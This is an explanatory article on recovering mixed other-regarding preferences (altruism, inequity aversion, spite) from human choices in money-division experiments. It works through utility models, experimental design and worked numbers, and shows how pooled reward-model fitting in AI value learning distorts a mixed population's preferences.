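# Recovering mixed other-regarding preferences from human choices for AI value learning

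## Preferences about other people's outcomes and how choices reveal them

An other-regarding preference, also called a social preference, depends on what other people get as well as what one gets oneself. Economists study these preferences mainly by having people divide real money with strangers. The preferences also matter for training AI systems on human choices, because people differ in how they weigh others' outcomes, but the usual methods fit a single utility function (a rule that scores each outcome by how much a person wants it) to everyone.

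A person chooses between two outcomes, (6, 6) and (6, 12), where the first number is her own payoff and the second is another person's. If she has inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, she picks (6, 6), because (6, 12) gives her less than the other person. If she is a surplus maximiser, who wants the largest total however it is divided, she picks (6, 12), because its total is 18 rather than 12. Her own payoff is 6 either way, so a selfish person has no reason to favour either outcome.

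Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, ran almost exactly this choice with 26 participants at Berkeley. The chooser got 400 either way, and the other person got 400 or 750. The unequal outcome received 69% of the choices and the equal one 31%. As Charness and Rabin note, the 31% includes competitive people, who like to do better than others, as well as inequity-averse people. The 69% may include selfish people as well as surplus maximisers, because the chooser's own payoff was the same either way. The two percentages therefore don't measure the shares of inequity-averse people and surplus maximisers.

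### Two weights and a map of types

A simple utility function can hold all of these motives:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

The weight w equals alpha when the person has less than the other (is behind) and beta when the person has more (is ahead). When payoffs are equal, w has no effect. In the opening choice, (6, 6) is worth 6 to everyone and (6, 12) is worth 6 + 6 × alpha, so a person prefers (6, 12) if alpha is positive and (6, 6) if it is negative. For example, a surplus maximiser with an alpha of 0.5 values (6, 12) at 9, while an inequity-averse person with an alpha of −0.3 values it at 4.2.

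Charness and Rabin set out this form, and Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) use it in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, calling its parameters alpha and beta. Both teams add terms for reciprocity, the wish to repay kind or unkind treatment. Reciprocity plays no part in a dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide money between themselves and another, because the other person has done nothing to repay.

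Two of Charness and Rabin's dictator games suggest why the model needs two weights rather than one. In the first, the chooser could move from (700, 200) to (600, 600), and 73% did. In the second, the chooser could move from (600, 300) to (500, 700), and 33% did. Both moves take 100 from the chooser and give the other person 400, but the second leaves the chooser behind. The groups were small (22 people at Berkeley and 36 in Barcelona) and came from different universities, though a gap this large is hard to explain by that alone. Someone with beta at 0.25 and alpha at 0 would give up the 100 in the first game but not in the second.

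The weights also determine how much a person will pay to change the other's payoff. A person with a positive weight w will pay up to w / (1 − w) dollars to raise the other's payoff by one dollar, which is $1 at w = 0.5 and about 33 cents at w = 0.25. A person with a negative weight will pay to lower the other's payoff. At w = −0.3, they will pay up to about 23 cents for each dollar the other loses.

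The common names for social preferences correspond to different combinations of alpha and beta. The last two columns of the table show what each kind of person would choose in two free choices, one when they are behind and one when they are ahead.

| Name | Alpha (behind) | Beta (ahead) | (6, 6) or (6, 12)? | (6, 6) or (6, 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | indifferent | indifferent |
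| Surplus-maximising | 0.5 | 0.5 | (6, 12) | (6, 6) |
| Altruistic | positive | positive | (6, 12) | (6, 6) |
| Inequity-averse | negative | positive | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| Behindness-averse | negative | near 0 | (6, 6) | nearly indifferent |
| Spiteful | negative | negative | (6, 6) | (6, 0) |

A surplus maximiser and an inequity-averse person make the same choices when they are ahead of the other person, though for different reasons, and differ only when they are behind. Surplus maximisation is also a single point inside the altruistic region, so a surplus maximiser can be told apart from a mild altruist only by choices in which helping the other person lowers the chooser's own payoff. When Charness and Rabin asked people to give up 25 of their own 400 to raise the other person's payoff from 400 to 750, about half agreed. Agreeing requires a weight on the other person's payoff (alpha) above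 about 0.07, which rules out selfishness but is far below the surplus maximiser's 0.5.

Names for these types vary between authors. Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, notes that spiteful people are also called competitive or status-seeking, behindness-averse people envious, and inequity-averse people difference-averse or egalitarian. Kerschbamer also shows that the classification holds without the straight-line formula. Four mild assumptions (for instance, that a person always wants more money for herself if the other's payoff is unchanged) imply that she is benevolent, neutral or malevolent when behind, and likewise when ahead, which gives nine patterns. The table omits a few of these, including neutrality when behind with benevolence when ahead, and benevolence when behind with malevolence when ahead, which Bruhin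 and colleagues consider implausible.

The sign of alpha is easy to misread. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 model of inequity aversion, which much of this literature uses, a positive alpha means a dislike of being behind, so the model's alpha is the negative of the alpha in the table.

Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, review some three decades of evidence and conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference, while a minority are purely self-interested. This conclusion is safer for the general public than for students. In the studies tabulated by one common test in the working-paper version, Fehr and Charness (2023), the selfish share ranges from 5% to 20% in broad population samples and from 29% to 58% in student samples. The measured share also depends on the lowest price at which the experiment lets people help or hurt someone. Someone who would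 pay 5 cents to give a stranger a dollar looks selfish if the lowest price on offer is 20 cents. That may be part of why Bruhin and colleagues, who used choices closely spaced around zero weight on the other person's payoff, found no separate selfish type among Swiss students.

### From preferences to noisy choices

People do not choose with perfect consistency, so a utility function needs a rule that turns differences in utility into probabilities. The standard rule is logistic:

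P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × [U(X) − U(Y)]))

Lambda is the choice sensitivity. When it is zero, the person picks at random, and when it is large, she almost always picks the better option. The formula can be derived by assuming that she perceives each option's true utility plus a random error, which varies each time, and chooses whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve, her choices follow the logistic rule exactly.

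With lambda at 1, the surplus maximiser from the opening example picks (6, 12) with probability 0.95, the inequity-averse person with alpha at −0.3 with probability 0.14, and a selfish person with probability 0.5. A low lambda adds scatter and can make the weights impossible to estimate. Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 of their 174 subjects, and those 14 had switched back and forth as the price of helping rose steadily. Their estimated sensitivity was close to zero, so their choices would be nearly random whatever their alpha.

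### The same rule in AI training

Value learning means inferring what people want from what they choose or say, so that an AI system can pursue it without anyone specifying the goal by hand. A leading method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the model to give higher numbers to the answers annotators picked. The result is a reward model, a utility function learned from human comparisons. Engineers then use it to train a language model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

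The fitting step nearly always assumes the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring answer y to answer y′ a logistic function of r(y) − r(y′), where r is the reward. With r = λU, this is the choice rule above. The estimation is also the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. In a dictator game where the chooser is behind in both options, that regression has two inputs, the difference in the chooser's own payoff and the difference in the other person's payoff. The two coefficients add up to λ, and α is the second coefficient divided by that sum. For example, coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 give a λ of 1 and an α of 0.1.

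Pairwise comparisons reveal only the differences between options' scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that adding a constant to every score does not change the predicted choices. A reward model also merges lambda, which measures how consistently a person chooses, into the reward, so it cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences from one who chooses very consistently. The two-weight utility avoids this second problem because its weights sum to one, so utility is measured in units of money.

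The analogy is limited because annotators compare texts, which do not come with labels stating what each person affected would receive. In money games, the relevant features are known in advance and only their weights must be estimated. A method that cannot recover a mixed population in this simpler case seems unlikely to do better on chat transcripts.

Liu and colleagues point out that the standard reward model assumes every annotator shares one preference mechanism. Under that assumption it makes no difference who answered, so engineers pool all the comparisons. They also have practical reasons to pool. According to Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, large preference datasets are often anonymous or hold too few comparisons per person to estimate anyone separately. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise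 Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, report that one dataset from LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A pooled fit treats disagreement between people as noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling recovers a score that partly reflects how the comparisons were sampled and fitted, not a neutral "human preference".

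### What it means to recover a population

What can one learn about people's alphas, betas and lambdas from a record of their choices between outcomes for themselves and others, perhaps with a record of who made each choice? "Recovering the population" could mean any of three things, and Liu and colleagues consider choosing among them harder than fitting a richer model.

The easiest target to recover is the average utility of each outcome across people. With the two-weight function, this requires only the average alpha and the average beta, because a person with those weights would assign each outcome the average utility. Averaging assumes that a unit of utility counts the same for everyone, which is an ethical assumption that choices cannot confirm. A harder target is the set of types and their shares of the population. A type is a group of people with the same preference parameters, and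 nobody directly observes who belongs to which type. The most detailed target is each person's own utility function.

Suppose half of a population has an alpha of 0.5, the other half has an alpha of −0.3, and everyone has a lambda of 1. About 55% of them would choose (6, 12) over (6, 6). A population in which everyone had an alpha of about 0.03 would produce the same share, so an analyst who saw only the pooled share and assumed a lambda of 1 would conclude that everyone is nearly selfish. That estimate matches neither type and is below the average alpha of 0.1. It is too low because the logistic curve flattens toward its ends, so the surplus maximisers' strong preference moves the pooled share less than proportionally.

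Asking more people the same single question would not help. Aiyer and Shao recount an earlier proof that one comparison per user can be too little to recover average utility, however many users take part. They then show that repeated comparisons from each user are enough to rank the options by average utility. This doesn't require precise estimates of each user's utility, because the errors largely cancel across users. Echenique and colleagues instead recover the average using the time each person takes to answer. Quick answers tend to signal strong preferences, so one choice per anonymous person is enough if their model of decision times holds. Both methods achieve the first target but not the other two. An average alpha of 0.1 is equally consistent with the split population above and with one in which everybody mildly prefers (6, 12).

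If we know the types and their shares, we can calculate the population average by weighting each type by its share. We may still be unable to tell which type a particular person belongs to, since that depends on how many choices the person has made and how informative those choices were. Knowing every individual's utility exactly would give us all of this information, but nobody ever has that knowledge. Bruhin and colleagues warn that estimates made one person at a time probably suffer from small-sample bias, even with the 117 choices per session they collected. Estimation error also spreads out these individual estimates, so a histogram of them tends to show more variety than the population contains.

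## Choosing the utility function and the choices to collect

The two-weight function is one of several that economists fit to choices about other people's payoffs. Before collecting data, an analyst must decide which motives the function will include, then write questions that people with different motives would answer differently. A mistake at either step can go unnoticed, because a function that omits a motive may still fit the recorded choices well.

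### Four candidate functions

The best-known candidate comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). For two people it is:

U = own − envy × max(other − own, 0) − guilt × max(own − other, 0)

Envy is the utility a person loses for each dollar she is behind, and guilt is the utility she loses for each dollar she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt call these parameters alpha and beta, but here those letters stand for the two weights.

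Collecting terms converts one notation into the other. When the person is behind, U = (1 + envy) × own − envy × other, so alpha equals minus envy. When she is ahead, U = (1 − guilt) × own + guilt × other, so beta equals guilt. Someone with an envy of 0.5 and a guilt of 0.25 has an alpha of −0.5 and a beta of 0.25.

The formula is therefore the two-weight function again, but with a narrower range of allowed values. Fehr and Schmidt require guilt to be at least 0 and below 1, and envy to be at least as large as guilt. This rules out surplus maximisers and altruists, who have a positive alpha, and spiteful people, who have a negative beta. Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people enjoy being ahead, but left them out because such people would hardly affect the outcomes of the bargaining and market experiments that the theory was meant to explain. This simplification is reasonable for predicting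 markets, but poor for finding out which types of people a population contains.

Charness and Rabin instead let the weights take either sign and compared how well different regions of weights fit people's choices. Of the 232 choices in their seven two-person dictator games, 97% were consistent with "social-welfare" preferences (both weights positive, with beta at least as large as alpha), 75% with inequity aversion and 68% with pure self-interest. A broad region can fit almost any choice, so the better test uses only the choices for which a region allows a single answer. On this test, social-welfare preferences correctly predicted 54 of 62 choices and inequity aversion 49 of 106. These scores depend on which games Charness and Rabin picked, but they are a good reason not to fix the sign of alpha in advance.

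Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) proposed that people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (revised 2026), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, use a simple version, which up to scale is:

U = own − k × (own / (own + other) − 1/2)²

The penalty is k/36 for (6, 12) and k/4 for (6, 0), so the penalty is nine times as large for being ahead by 6 as for being behind by 6. No value of k makes a person prefer both (6, 12) to (6, 6) and (6, 6) to (6, 0), so this version cannot represent a surplus maximiser.

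The last candidate is the constant-elasticity function, which Andreoni and Miller (2002) and Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) fitted to choices about how much to give away. Breitmoser (2012), in *Modeling choice and estimating utility in simple experimental games*, reanalysed Andreoni and Miller's data with nearly this form:

U = [(1 − a) × own^r + a × other^r]^(1/r)

When r is 1, this is the two-weight function with alpha and beta both equal to a. As r falls, the person cares more about whoever has less, and when r is very negative only the smaller payoff counts. For example, with a at 0.5 and r at −1, (6, 0) is worth 0, (6, 6) is worth 6 and (6, 12) is worth 8. The other person's first 6 dollars add 6 to utility and the next 6 add only 2.

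Because a lies between 0 and 1, utility never falls when the other person gets more. As Bruhin and colleagues point out, this rules out behindness aversion. An analyst who fits the function to a behindness-averse person's choices will estimate that a is near zero and conclude that the person is selfish.

One advantage of the constant-elasticity function is that its curvature lets it predict a 7–3 split when a person can divide $10 with a stranger in any way. The two-weight function never predicts this. It predicts that she keeps everything if beta is below 0.5, and that she splits the money equally if beta is above 0.5 and alpha is below 0.5. The difference matters less for choices between two fixed options. Bruhin and colleagues used such choices in their experiment and could not reject the linear form when they also tried the curved one. Two-option questions also suit the logistic choice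 rule. Breitmoser found that the rule's usual extension to many options fitted poorly when people chose among dozens of possible splits, and that a rule treating neighbouring splits as similar did better.

### What happens to a motive the function leaves out

If an altruist with an alpha of 0.25 and a beta of 0.4 is ahead in every question, Fehr and Schmidt's function fits her choices perfectly, with a guilt of 0.4. But the rule that envy is at least as large as guilt forces alpha to −0.4 or below. The fitted function therefore predicts that, when behind, she would pay at least 29 cents to take a dollar away from the other person, when in fact she would pay up to 33 cents to give that person a dollar.

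Bruhin and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in a 2008 study by Bellemare and colleagues, which found a large amount of inequity aversion using a utility function that excluded both altruism and pure selfishness. The omission is probably not the whole explanation, because about two-thirds of people were inequity-averse in a later study that did not impose this restriction. That study, which Bruhin and colleagues also cite, used Kerschbamer's test on 3,500 people in a German panel.

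### A search over 526 functions

Stanley and colleagues tried to measure how much such omissions matter. In their main experiment, 73 undergraduates played online in groups of four to eight, taking turns as chooser and predictor. The chooser had eight seconds to pick one of two allocations. The computer drew each of the four payoffs at random from 1 to 5 points, which makes 625 possible questions. The predictor guessed the choice and then saw it. Each student gave about 120 responses, for course credit rather than money.

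The team then built utility functions from 17 on/off settings, such as whether to include altruism, whether to separate envy from guilt, and whether to raise payoffs to a power. Dropping redundant combinations left 526 functions. They fitted each function separately for each student and ranked the functions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of misfit plus a penalty for each parameter. A lower BIC is better, and researchers usually treat a difference of 10 points as decisive.

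The winner has seven parameters:

U(A) = s × (own gain)^p + v × (other's gain)^q − envy × (amount behind)^r − guilt × (amount ahead)^r

Here, a gain is the payoff in option A minus the payoff in option B, s is self-interest and v is altruism. Removing altruism raised the BIC (lower is better) by about 442 points. Merging envy and guilt raised it by 233, using one exponent throughout by 193, and fixing self-interest at 1 by 135. Stanley and colleagues conclude that simpler functions make different motives hard to tell apart. For example, without an altruism term, someone who likes hurting others looks merely competitive.

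The classic functions ranked low. Constant elasticity came 255th, Charness and Rabin's function 268th, Fehr and Schmidt's 292nd and Bolton and Ockenfels's 454th. These ranks need some caution. The version of Charness and Rabin's function in the contest kept both weights between 0 and 1, so it could not represent behindness aversion. With the parameter ranges the paper gives, every case of that version is also a case of the paper's Fehr–Schmidt function. Both have two parameters, so the narrower one should never fit better, yet it did, by 184 points. The team checked for this kind of error among pairs of functions they had linked as special cases, but those pairs did not include Charness and Rabin's function.

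Separating altruism from envy and guilt is a bigger problem. Suppose all the exponents are 1. A person with self-interest 1, altruism 0, envy 0.2 and guilt 0.4 then has an alpha of −0.2 and a beta of 0.4. So does a person with self-interest 0.8, altruism 0.2, envy 0.4 and guilt 0.2. The two would make the same choice in every possible question, although the first has more guilt than envy and the second has more envy than guilt. Splitting envy from guilt therefore does not make both identifiable when altruism and self-interest are also free, contrary to what Stanley and colleagues state in a footnote. Only the exponents can separate the motives, and the experiment measures them badly. In the team's simulations, with known parameters and 60 choices per chooser, the correlation between true and estimated exponents was 0.39 for one's own payoff, 0.67 for altruism and 0.37 for the exponent shared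 by envy and guilt.

This weakens the paper's most surprising result, that guilt outweighs envy (0.26 against 0.02 on average), the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The team checked the result by scoring two simulated agents without exponents against the students' choices, one with envy at 0.75 and guilt at 0.25 and the other with those values swapped. But the envious agent with self-interest and altruism both at 0.5 makes exactly the same choices as the guilty agent with self-interest at 1 and altruism at 0, so the check cannot show which motive drove the students' choices.

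The same goes for the finding that a third of choosers have a negative altruism weight, which Stanley and colleagues describe as malice. A person with an altruism weight of −0.2 and a guilt weight of 0.6 may still be generous whenever she is ahead. About 11% of choosers also had a negative weight on their own payoff. Stanley and colleagues argue that strategy cannot explain this, because choosing this way only loses points. But the students were unpaid and had eight seconds to answer, so they may sometimes have chosen carelessly.

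The two weights are more reliable, because they stay the same when a change in altruism is offset by changes in guilt and envy. Ignoring the exponents, the students' average parameters imply an alpha of about 0.04 and a beta of about 0.42. These values agree with Charness and Rabin's regressions, in which people put almost no weight on the other's payoff when behind and a large weight on it when ahead.

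The search also suggests that different people may not need different formulas. Using the winning function for everyone, with individual parameters, closed 95% of the gap between random guessing and using each student's own best function. Adding a second function, which treats payoffs as gains or losses relative to the midpoint of 3, raised this to 98%. The second function fit 37 of the 73 students better, but the improvement was small. An analyst fitting several types can reasonably start by giving them all the same formula with different parameters.

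### How people infer each other's preferences

In a separate experiment by Stanley and colleagues, 83 people watched four computer characters make choices and predicted what each would do next. One character maximised the total payoff, one was selfish, one was competitive and one always lowered its own payoff. The team compared these predictions with those of a Bayesian observer, which starts with a probability distribution over the weights a character places on its own and the other's payoff. After each choice, the observer raises the probability of weights that made the choice likely and lowers the rest.

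This model scored 5,811 on a measure of misfit where lower is better, compared with 10,684 for a model that never learned and 13,272 for random guessing. The team also tried more than 15,000 models in which the observer believes that everyone belongs to one of a few types. The best of these scored about 8,470. People seem to place others on a continuous scale rather than sort them into types, at least with two weights to learn and many observations. The population itself may still contain types, as it did in this experiment, which had exactly four characters.

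The students who predicted each other's choices in the main experiment were too pessimistic. The same rough conversion puts their starting expectations at an alpha of −0.09 and a beta of 0.19, less than half the generosity choosers showed when ahead. Stanley and colleagues also found no significant correlation between students' own preferences and what they expected of others. Asking people to predict what others want would therefore be a poor substitute for recording others' choices.

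### Motives that depend on more than the outcome

All the functions so far depend only on who ends up with what. If people also respond to how the outcome came about, the estimated weights will include the effect of that response.

Reciprocity can change choices a lot. In Charness and Rabin's dictator games, about half of the choosers gave up 25 to raise the other person's payoff by 350. When the other person had first turned down 550 each, only 7% did so in Barcelona and 18% in Berkeley. An analyst who fitted a purely distributional function to these later choices would conclude that most of these people have an alpha below 0.07, even though many of them would have helped someone who had not acted selfishly. Charness and Rabin add a third parameter that lowers both weights when the other person has misbehaved.

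A second such motive is Kantian moral concern, which means judging an action by what would happen if the other person acted the same way. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (Van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) adds a term for it, with weight kappa on the payoff a person would get if her opponent used her own strategy. If two people each have an even chance of being the dictator, the formula implies that a person without envy or guilt chooses whatever maximises own + kappa × other. This is the same as having alpha and beta both equal to kappa / (1 + kappa). When kappa is 1, both weights are 0.5, so these choices cannot distinguish a fully Kantian person from a surplus maximiser.

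To separate the motives, Van Leeuwen and Alger had 136 people play 18 games in which one player moves after the other, and asked them what they expected their opponents to do. Most people's behaviour was compatible with some Kantian concern. Adding reciprocity to the utility function changed the estimates of envy and guilt but left the Kantian estimate almost unchanged. Weights estimated from games like these therefore depend on which other motives the analyst included. Anonymous dictator games avoid the problem of reciprocity, but Kantian concern can still affect choices if people expect to play both roles.

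### How prices bracket a weight

Suppose a person can give up c dollars to raise the other's payoff by d dollars. She loses (1 − w) × c and gains w × d, so she agrees if w is above c / (c + d). Giving up $1 to raise the other's payoff by $1 requires a weight above 0.5, so agreeing when she is behind shows an alpha above 0.5. Giving up $1 to raise it by $3 requires a weight above 0.25, and by $10, above 0.09. Someone who would give up $1 to raise the other's payoff by $3, but not by $1, has a weight between 0.25 and 0.5.

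Offering her the choice to pay to lower the other's payoff puts bounds on a negative weight w. She will give up c to take away a larger amount d if w is below −c / (d − c). Paying 1 to take away 3 shows that w is below −0.5, and paying 1 to take away 10 shows that it is below −0.11.

Because choices are noisy, a single answer is weak evidence of a person's weight. A person with a weight of 0.12 and a choice sensitivity of 1 agrees to give up 1 to raise the other's payoff by 10 only 58% of the time, though her weight is above the threshold for agreeing. Offering several trade-offs with thresholds on each side of the likely weight is better than offering one.

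The two options in a choice should also both leave the chooser behind or both leave the chooser ahead, though either option can be level. Otherwise the choice depends on both alpha and beta. For example, someone who prefers (8, 12) to (10, 5) reveals only that 4 × alpha + 5 × beta is above 2. An alpha of 0.5 with a beta of 0.1 fits that choice, and so does an alpha of −0.2 with a beta of 0.6. A person with the first pair would help someone richer, whereas a person with the second would pay to make that richer person poorer.

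### Why choices that only allow giving are not enough

In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, as Breitmoser describes it, 176 people each made eight decisions about how many tokens to pass to another person. Depending on the decision, they had to give up between a third of a point and 3 points to raise the other's payoff by one point. This is a good range of exchange rates, but nobody could give up points to lower the other's payoff. Selfish people, spiteful people, and behindness-averse people with a beta near 0 would all keep everything in all eight decisions. If preferences are linear, so would anyone with a beta between 0 and 0.25, because they wouldn't give up even a third of a point to raise the other's payoff by one point.

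The design also measures beta much better than alpha. A person who starts with everything is ahead until the payoffs are equal. If she stops there, her alpha could be −0.5 or slightly above 0. Only people who give beyond equality show that they would help someone richer than themselves.

In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) therefore let people pay either to raise or to lower another person's payoff, and varied the cost of each. The chance to lower a richer person's payoff separates inequity-averse people, who will pay for it, from altruists, who will not.

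### The equality equivalence test

Kerschbamer designed a short test of whether people will give up some of their own payoff to raise or lower another person's, both when they are behind and when they are ahead. Each question offers an equal allocation and an unequal one. The unequal option leaves the chooser behind in one list of questions and ahead in the other. Down each list, the other person's payoffs stay fixed while the chooser's payoff in the unequal option rises. Where she switches to the unequal option shows how much she would pay for, or to avoid, the change in the other's payoff.

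The table shows an example in which the equal option is always (10, 10). The thresholds follow from the two-weight function.

| Chooser's payoff in the unequal option | Takes it when the other gets 13 if | Takes it when the other gets 7 if |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | alpha is above 0.4 | beta is below −2 |
| 9 | alpha is above 0.25 | beta is below −0.5 |
| 10 | alpha is above 0 | beta is below 0 |
| 11 | alpha is above −0.5 | beta is below 0.25 |
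| 12 | alpha is above −2 | beta is below 0.4 |

An inequity-averse person with an alpha of −0.3 and a beta of 0.3 switches at 11 in the first list and at 12 in the second. In both lists, a selfish person takes the unequal option at 11, refuses it at 9, and may choose either option at 10. Anyone who takes the unequal option at 9 and refuses it at 11 in the same list either has made a mistake or does not want more money.

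Choosing (9, 13) over (10, 10) means paying to help someone who will end up richer than the chooser, whatever the shape of the utility function. The two switching points together also give a rough measure of how strong each concern is. Holzmeister and Kerschbamer (2019) provide a ready-made version for the experiment software oTree.

These ten questions would not identify surplus maximisers, because anyone with both weights above 0.4 gives the same answers. Adding own payoffs of 7.2 and 6.8 to the first list would put thresholds at about 0.48 and 0.52.

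Predicting other choices from the results requires assuming that concern for the other person depends only on whether she is ahead or behind, not on how far. Krawczyk and Le Lec, in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, modified the test to check this assumption and found that it generally holds. But Stanley and colleagues estimated average exponents of about 1.3 to 1.4 on altruism and on envy and guilt, which suggests that large gaps matter more than proportionally. Their experiment recovers exponents for individuals poorly, so a piecewise-linear utility function still seems a sensible default for moderate payoffs.

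### Checking an existing dataset

Anyone who wants to recover social preferences from choices that someone else collected can check the following:

- **Payoffs.** The data should state what each person would have received under the option the chooser rejected as well as the one chosen.
- **Both sides.** Some questions should keep the chooser behind in both options and others should keep her ahead.
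- **Both directions.** People should have had chances to lower the other's payoff as well as to raise it, both for free and at a cost.
- **Prices.** Computing c / (c + d) for every helpful choice shows which weights the data can separate. A gap between 0 and 0.25 will make mild altruists look selfish, and surplus maximisers need thresholds close to 0.5.
- **Totals.** If the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, helping a poorer person and reducing inequality are the same act.
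- **Context.** Earlier moves by the other person, a chance of meeting again, or an equal chance of having either role can all change the estimated weights.
- **Simulation.** Generating choices from known parameters on the same questions, and then fitting the function to them, shows which parameters the data can recover.

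## Fitting one utility function to pooled choices

In a hypothetical population, 70% of people are surplus maximisers with an alpha of 0.5 and 30% are inequity-averse with an alpha of −0.5. Everyone has a choice sensitivity of 1. An analyst records their choices without names and fits a single alpha to all of them. No option gives the chooser more than the other person, so beta doesn't affect the choices.

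### Three populations and their pooled alphas

Given a choice between (6, 6) and (6, 12), a surplus maximiser values (6, 12) 3 units more and picks it 95.3% of the time. An inequity-averse person values it 3 units less and picks it 4.7% of the time. The share of all choices going to (6, 12) is therefore 0.7 × 95.3% + 0.3 × 4.7%, or 68.1%.

The analyst looks for the single alpha that would produce the 68.1% share. Under the logistic rule, that share corresponds to a utility difference of ln(0.681 / 0.319), or about 0.76. The utility difference between the two options is 6 × alpha, so the pooled alpha is 0.126, which is lower than the population average of 0.2.

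The estimate is again too low because the logistic curve flattens as the utility difference grows. Increasing a person's utility difference from 0 to 1 makes her 23 percentage points more likely to choose the better option, but increasing it from 2 to 3 adds only 7 points.

The pooled alpha reproduces the answers to this question perfectly but does badly on a different one. Between (5, 6) and (6, 12), it predicts that 16% would choose (5, 6), when 27% would. An inequity-averse person chooses (5, 6) 82% of the time, because she will give up 1 to reduce the other person's payoff from 12 to 6. A surplus maximiser chooses it 3% of the time, by mistake. Someone with the pooled alpha of 0.126 would also choose it only by mistake, so the fit treats a minority's deliberate choice as noise. Using the true average alpha would make the prediction worse, at 12%.

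The table compares this population with two others.

| Population | Average alpha | Share choosing (6, 12) over (6, 6) | Pooled alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at 0.5, 30% at −0.5 | 0.2 | 68.1% | 0.126 |
| 50% at 0.5, 50% at −0.5 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 35% at 0.5, 65% at −0.2 | 0.045 | 48.4% | −0.011 |

In the 50/50 population, the two types' alphas cancel out. The pooled alpha equals their average, which describes a selfish person, although nobody in this population is selfish. It predicts that 27% would choose (5, 6) over (6, 12), but the actual share is 42%. A pooled alpha near zero, such as the one from Charness and Rabin's regressions, could therefore come from people who don't care about the other's payoff or from a mix of people who want to raise it and people who want to lower it.

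In the 65/35 population the pooled alpha has the wrong sign. The surplus maximisers gain 3 units each from (6, 12) and the others lose 1.2, so the average person gains 0.35 × 3 − 0.65 × 1.2, or 0.27. But the surplus maximisers choose (6, 12) at a rate only 45 percentage points above an even split, while the others choose it at a rate 27 points below. The surplus maximisers' preference is 2.5 times as strong but shifts their choices only 1.7 times as far. That isn't enough to outweigh the larger group, so (6, 6) gets 51.6% of the choices.

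### The estimate depends on the questions

In a mixed population, the pooled alpha depends on the question, whereas if everyone had the same alpha, any informative question would give the same estimate with enough data. The next table shows the pooled alpha estimated from a choice between (6, 6) and an option that gives the other person more.

| Alternative to (6, 6) | Pooled alpha, 70/30 population | Pooled alpha, 65/35 population |
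|---|---|---|
| (6, 7) | 0.197 | 0.042 |
| (6, 8) | 0.187 | 0.033 |
| (6, 12) | 0.126 | −0.011 |
| (6, 18) | 0.070 | −0.033 |

For small gifts the logistic curve is almost straight, so the pooled alpha is close to the average. An analyst who only wants the average could ask about small differences, as long as everyone has the same choice sensitivity. But the answers would then be close to coin flips. In the 65/35 population, 51.05% choose (6, 7) over (6, 6), and it would take about 9,000 answers to distinguish that from 50% at two standard errors. Real people may also ignore very small differences.

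Asking the 70/30 population only about (5, 6) and (6, 12) gives a pooled alpha of 0.003. Asking this question and the original one equally often gives 0.083, which predicts neither answer correctly. Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this. When no single utility function can reproduce the choice shares, the standard fit finds the one whose predictions are closest on average, and each pair of options counts in proportion to how often people compared it. (The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.)

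An analyst would usually estimate lambda as well as alpha. With both free, the fit reproduces the answers to both questions exactly, with a lambda of 0.38 and an alpha of 0.33, but both estimates are wrong. Disagreement between types now looks like carelessness, and alpha is too high instead of too low. The error shows up on a third question, where these values predict that 82% would choose (6, 18) over (6, 6), but the actual share is 70%.

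### Pooled learning as a Borda count

A reward model doesn't solve this problem, even though it is more flexible than the two-weight function and can in principle give every option its own score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a score for each option that can be set independently.

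At the best fit, no small change to any one option's score can improve the predictions, which is true only when each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. In a model with one score per option, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the actual win rates.

If people reliably choose one option over another, Borda count ignores how much more they value it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. For options from 0.8 up, half the population values them at twice their number and the other half at zero. Every option's average utility therefore equals its number. But option 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as option 0.4, because half the people rank it near the top and half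 at the bottom. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda count.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. That is not always a fault, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that Borda count gives voters a reason to lie. A voter might rank her favourite's main rival last to help her favourite win.

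Siththaranjan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for Borda count and average utility to rank options the same way. It concerns the gap between a random person's utility for an option and that option's average utility. If these gaps are independent across options and all have the same distribution (plus a mild condition that rules out odd distributions), then the pooled fit ranks the options by average utility.

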